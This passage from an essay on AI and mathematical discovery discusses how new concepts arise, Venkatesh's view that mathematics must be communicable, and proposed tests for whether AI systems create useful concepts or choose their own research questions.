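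Concepts also affect which discoveries people can make. Engineers and statisticians often need the eigenvalues of a matrix, numbers that describe how it stretches space. The standard method splits the matrix *A* into a product *QR*, multiplies the parts in the opposite order to get *RQ*, and repeats. The eigenvalues usually appear on the diagonal. Venkatesh regards this as a remarkable piece of pure mathematics, but pure mathematicians did not discover it. They knew the splitting as a fact about sets of directions in space, and in those terms swapping the order makes little sense. Their description was correct, but it made the next step hard to see, just as writing numbers with Greek letters made it hard to see the likeness between 2 and 20.

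This makes the line between new answers and new concepts less clear. In Boden's terms, the AI systems of 2026 explored existing spaces, but a searcher who describes a problem differently changes which ideas are nearby. Many human concepts probably began this way, as tricks that turned out to be useful more than once. Venkatesh recalls that he and his co-authors worked out much of a theory about "hyperspherical varieties" before they had a definition of them, using only examples, operations and a list of properties. A machine could also use a new concept for some time before it or anyone else named it.

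Venkatesh thinks machines may change mathematics so thoroughly that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could hardly understand one another. But he doesn't think the number of solved problems should decide what mathematics becomes. He adopts Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh's definition of mathematics as the study of mental objects with reproducible properties, and concludes that being communicable is part of what defines it. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody understands is incomplete as mathematics. It could still be a discovery in the sense relevant to Kruel's argument, as long as the machine can use what it found.

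### Signs of a machine-made conceptual revolution

Historians usually recognise a conceptual revolution by what people do afterwards. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel says that confirming one can take as long as a century. Some signs, however, should appear much sooner.

The plainest sign of a new concept is that researchers use a machine's terms on problems it was never given. They should also begin to ask questions that nobody could have stated without those terms. One could search new papers for conjectures whose wording depends on a definition that first appeared in a machine's proof. Researchers have already applied the Markov chain method for primitive sets to several problems, but all of those problems predate it.

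A good concept should also shorten work already done. Suppose researchers found a construction that kept appearing in machine-made proofs but was absent from the earlier literature. They could give its definition to one copy of a model but not to another, then compare how much searching each copy needed to solve unrelated problems. If the copy with the definition needed far less, that would show within days that the concept was useful, even if no person found it natural. A model trained only on older texts would suit this test because the concept could not have been in its training data.

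The strongest sign would be a model that chose the question. Researchers would have to give it a broad aim, such as making a subject easier to learn or its calculations shorter, and let it decide what to change. Every result in the table at the start of this section began with a problem that people had already stated. Defector mentions one attempt at a less well-defined goal, in which an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens and failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have been trying to find such a theory for most of a century, so one failure is weak evidence about what AI can do. Repeating such attempts with successive models, and publishing the failures too, would test Kruel's argument better than solving another hundred conjectures.
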